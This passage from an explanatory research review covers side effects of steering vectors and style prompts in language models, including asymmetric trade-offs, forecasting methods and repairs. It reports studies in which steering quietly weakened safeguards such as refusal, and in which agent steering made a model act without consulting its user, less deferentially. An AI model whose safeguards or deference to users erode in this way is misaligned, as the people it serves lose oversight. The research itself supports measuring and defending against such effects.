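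On the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness makes answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes them less thorough. Among pairs of attributes that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Further statistical tests confirmed all 39 of these reversals on the smaller Gemma, 89 of 90 on the larger one and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

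Engineers often try to predict side effects by checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. When those effects have opposite signs, one prediction must be wrong. Across all pairs, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement reached 23%.

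Simple versions of the training-data explanation have the same problem. If thorough texts disclose uncertainty more often than average, then texts that disclose uncertainty must also be thorough more often than average. Co-occurrence alone can't explain why asking for thoroughness increases disclosure of uncertainty while asking for disclosure reduces thoroughness. A plausible explanation is that each request causes a different set of changes. A thorough answer has room to mention its limits, but an answer that dwells on what nobody knows may leave out other useful information.

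Ong and colleagues found a better way to forecast side effects, using only text from the unsteered model. They learned a map, W, that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later. They also learned a probe for each behavior, r, that recognizes the behavior from the activations there. For a steering vector v, the forecast is

forecast = (Wv) · r

Strengthening one behavior may affect another even when the cosine between their vectors is zero, which suggests no side effect. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.8, −0.6), and the probe for the second behavior reads the second number, the forecast is −0.6, so strengthening the first behavior should weaken the second.

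Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. On pairs where both methods could make a prediction, the new method beat cosine similarity by only one to four percentage points, which could be chance. It was clearly better at ranking side effects, and it also works for behaviors that have no usable steering vector. It was worse at predicting size alone than a guess based only on which behaviors tend to change no matter what the engineers steer.

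### Style words in prompts

Prompts can cause these effects too, not just steering vectors. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, tested 13 style words that often appear in the prompts of published chatbot studies, including "friendly", "professional", "expert" and "efficient". They gave eight models instructions such as "be friendly" and compared each answer with one written without a style instruction. A model judge then picked the answer that was more professional, more efficient and so on. The researchers asked for the same length in both conditions, so length is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

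In everyday conversation, "friendly" significantly lowered judged professionalism in six of the eight models. Llama 3.1 8B's friendly answers won 37.6% of comparisons on professionalism and Gemma 4 31B's won 16%, where no effect would give 50%. Over all pairs of different style words, the average win rate was 16.6 points away from 50%. Similarity between the words explained 12.9% of the variation, so overlap in meaning again seems to account for only a small part of the side effects.

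GPT-5.5 judged the same answers for five of the models. It agreed with the original judge on 76% of individual comparisons, and the two judges' win rates for each pair of words had a correlation of 0.98. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one judge, but two language models could share a bias, and no people rated the answers.

Cho and colleagues also found pairs of attributes that affected each other in opposite ways. "Helpful" made everyday answers more outgoing, while "outgoing" made them less helpful. Their examples fit the idea of bundles. Friendly answers from one model added words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance and good wishes. Expert answers were less efficient because they added alternatives and special cases that made the part the user needed harder to find.

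An overall score can hide this kind of trade-off. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions, with and without an instruction to answer as a suitable expert. In the best version, the expert role raised the judged depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over six qualities barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38. A person comparing the two answers overall might have no preference, even though one was deeper and the other clearer. The expert answers were also longer, which may account for part of both changes.

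### Five agent traits

Side effects may matter more for an agent, because a change in style can change what it does. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built steering vectors for five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model did 50 simulated tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were requests for help.

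The vectors were almost at right angles to one another, with a highest cosine of 0.086. Yet adding any of them made the model less likely to ask the user. The table gives effect sizes, meaning the change in the average divided by the typical spread, where 0.8 is usually considered large:

| Vector added | Completed the task without asking the user | Number of other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
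| Eagerness to use tools | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Even the vector for deference made the model defer less. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly affect one tendency, whether the model acts or defers. The vectors differed, though, in the kind of action they encouraged. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code. With the tool-use vector, applied at a higher strength, 88% were web searches.

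The evidence for a single tendency is weaker than it appears from the first column. An agent that did nothing also counted as not asking the user, and the vectors for persistence and risk-taking mostly reduced requests for help without significantly increasing other tool calls. The measures of autonomy and deference were also exact opposites, so a vector that raised one had to lower the other. The claim therefore rests mainly on the other three vectors, which all increased action.

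This result also comes from one researcher studying one model, who counted tool calls instead of judging the traits directly. Most of the vectors act at different layers, so the angles between them are hard to interpret. Still, the result agrees with Ong and colleagues' finding that vectors pointing in unrelated directions can have overlapping effects on behavior.

### Effects on safety

An engineer may steer for one purpose and weaken a safeguard without noticing. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small models to make up fewer facts, show less bias or refuse less often. They used five steering methods and measured the effects on everything else in a set of 18 tests. Their measure of entanglement is

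entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

The square means that an unrequested improvement counts just as much as an unrequested decline.

Side effects were largest for social behaviors, such as flattery, and for moral and political judgments. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. The direction of a side effect could depend on the model. Steering that reduced one kind of factual error moved one model's political opinions to the left and another's to the right. Different methods aimed at the same behavior also had different side effects, so test results for one method are weak evidence about another.

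Engineers could not have safely relied on angles to predict changes in refusal here either, because in Ong and colleagues' data, vectors closer to the model's refusal direction did not have a larger positive effect on refusal. Engineers have to measure the safety behaviors they care about after steering, even when the attribute they changed seems harmless.

### Deciding what should stay fixed

A user who asks for a "less formal" letter doesn't say what else may change. They may want the same content and length, but an informal letter needs different words and perhaps shorter sentences, so they probably want some other changes. A system that prevents all of them could make the request harder to fulfill.

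One answer is to name what should stay. Cho and colleagues tried this with prompts such as "be friendly but professional", and compared it with three other repairs. One added a steering vector for the second style. The other two trained the model on answers written with the longer prompt, either by imitating them or by preferring them to answers that were only friendly. For each model and type of conversation, they chose the pair of styles where the measured effect conflicted most with the similarity of the words, so these are harder cases than usual. The numbers are average changes in win rate, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the other two:

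| Repair | Requested style | Second style | Points lost per point recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming both styles in the prompt | −13.5 | +28.5 | 0.47 |
| Adding a steering vector | −21.9 | +19.2 | 1.14 |
| Training on preference pairs | −26.9 | +29.8 | 0.90 |
| Training by imitation | −22.1 | +26.6 | 0.83 |

Every repair weakened the requested style on average, and naming both styles in the prompt weakened it least. The comparison is slightly uneven because the prompt result covers all eight models and the others only six. The size of the loss also varied. When Llama 3.1 8B had to be curious and informative, its win rate for curiosity fell from 87% to 67% with this longer prompt and to below 50% with every other method. Gemma 4 E4B, by contrast, became more efficient without becoming less expert.

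The preference pairs may have done the most damage because the losing answer was usually the friendlier one. Training on them could teach the model to be less friendly as well as more professional.

None of these repairs holds the second style constant. Cho and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the win rate ended up on the desired side of 50%, however far past it went. In one case, "professional" had lowered Qwen3.5-9B's win rate for friendliness to 40%. Naming both styles in the prompt raised it to 73%, so naming an attribute can work as a request for more of it. Training on preference pairs raised it to 96%. A user who wanted a professional answer that was no less friendly than usual would instead get a much friendlier one.

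When Chang and colleagues told a model to change nothing else, the side effects remained severe, so a general instruction doesn't replace naming the attribute that should stay the same. Naming several attributes also has a drawback, since Labroo and colleagues found that models control two attributes less well than one.

Engineers can penalize changes to attributes the feedback didn't name, as Guan and colleagues did when they trained RBA-Local to prefer small, isolated changes. The penalty must still allow the requested change. Chang and colleagues' penalty on the full steering error allowed it and improved calibration, but did not reduce side effects on average.

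Siu and colleagues used a filter that needs no list of attributes. They compared the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions with and without steering, and discarded any setting that changed them too much. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusals and factual errors, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the kind they were targeting. This usually gave a better balance between effectiveness and entanglement, but it didn't eliminate side effects for any target. It worked poorly for bias because the system steered on many unrelated prompts.

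A narrower penalty requires knowing what to look for. Hahm and colleagues prevented an unwanted behavior by first training the model to unlearn it, but they knew which behavior to target because they had planted it.

The remaining option is to let users correct side effects as they notice them, by giving feedback on each attribute that shifted. This suits people who can't predict what will go wrong but can recognize it, and it lets them accept side effects they don't mind. It works less well the more each correction undoes the previous one.

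Opposite effects make the process confusing, but it can still work. Suppose each unit of thoroughness adds half a unit of hedging, and each unit of hedging removes half a unit of thoroughness. A user asks for one more unit of thoroughness, then asks to remove the extra half unit of hedging. Removing it adds a quarter of a unit of thoroughness, so the user now has to say "less thorough". The error keeps shrinking, as in the example of the robot's softness and speed. But a learner that assumes each correction changes only the named attribute would treat "more thorough" and "less thorough" as contradictory.

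None of these studies had users make such a series of corrections. The closest test is Cho and colleagues' repair with a steering vector, which adds a second style after the prompt has set the first. For every point of win rate the repair recovered for the second style, the first lost 1.14 points. This ratio is only a rough guide, because a one-point change in win rate doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. But if restoring the first style caused a similar loss in the second, repeated corrections would make things worse. Rewriting the prompt to name both styles would be a better way to make the user's second correction.

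Users also have to notice the side effect, which is hard when the answer seems about as good overall. Before making a change, a system could use forecasts like Ong and colleagues' to ask users about likely side effects, for example whether they would accept more hedging in a more thorough answer. At the forecasts' current accuracy, between a fifth and a third of these warnings would be wrong about the direction of the side effect.
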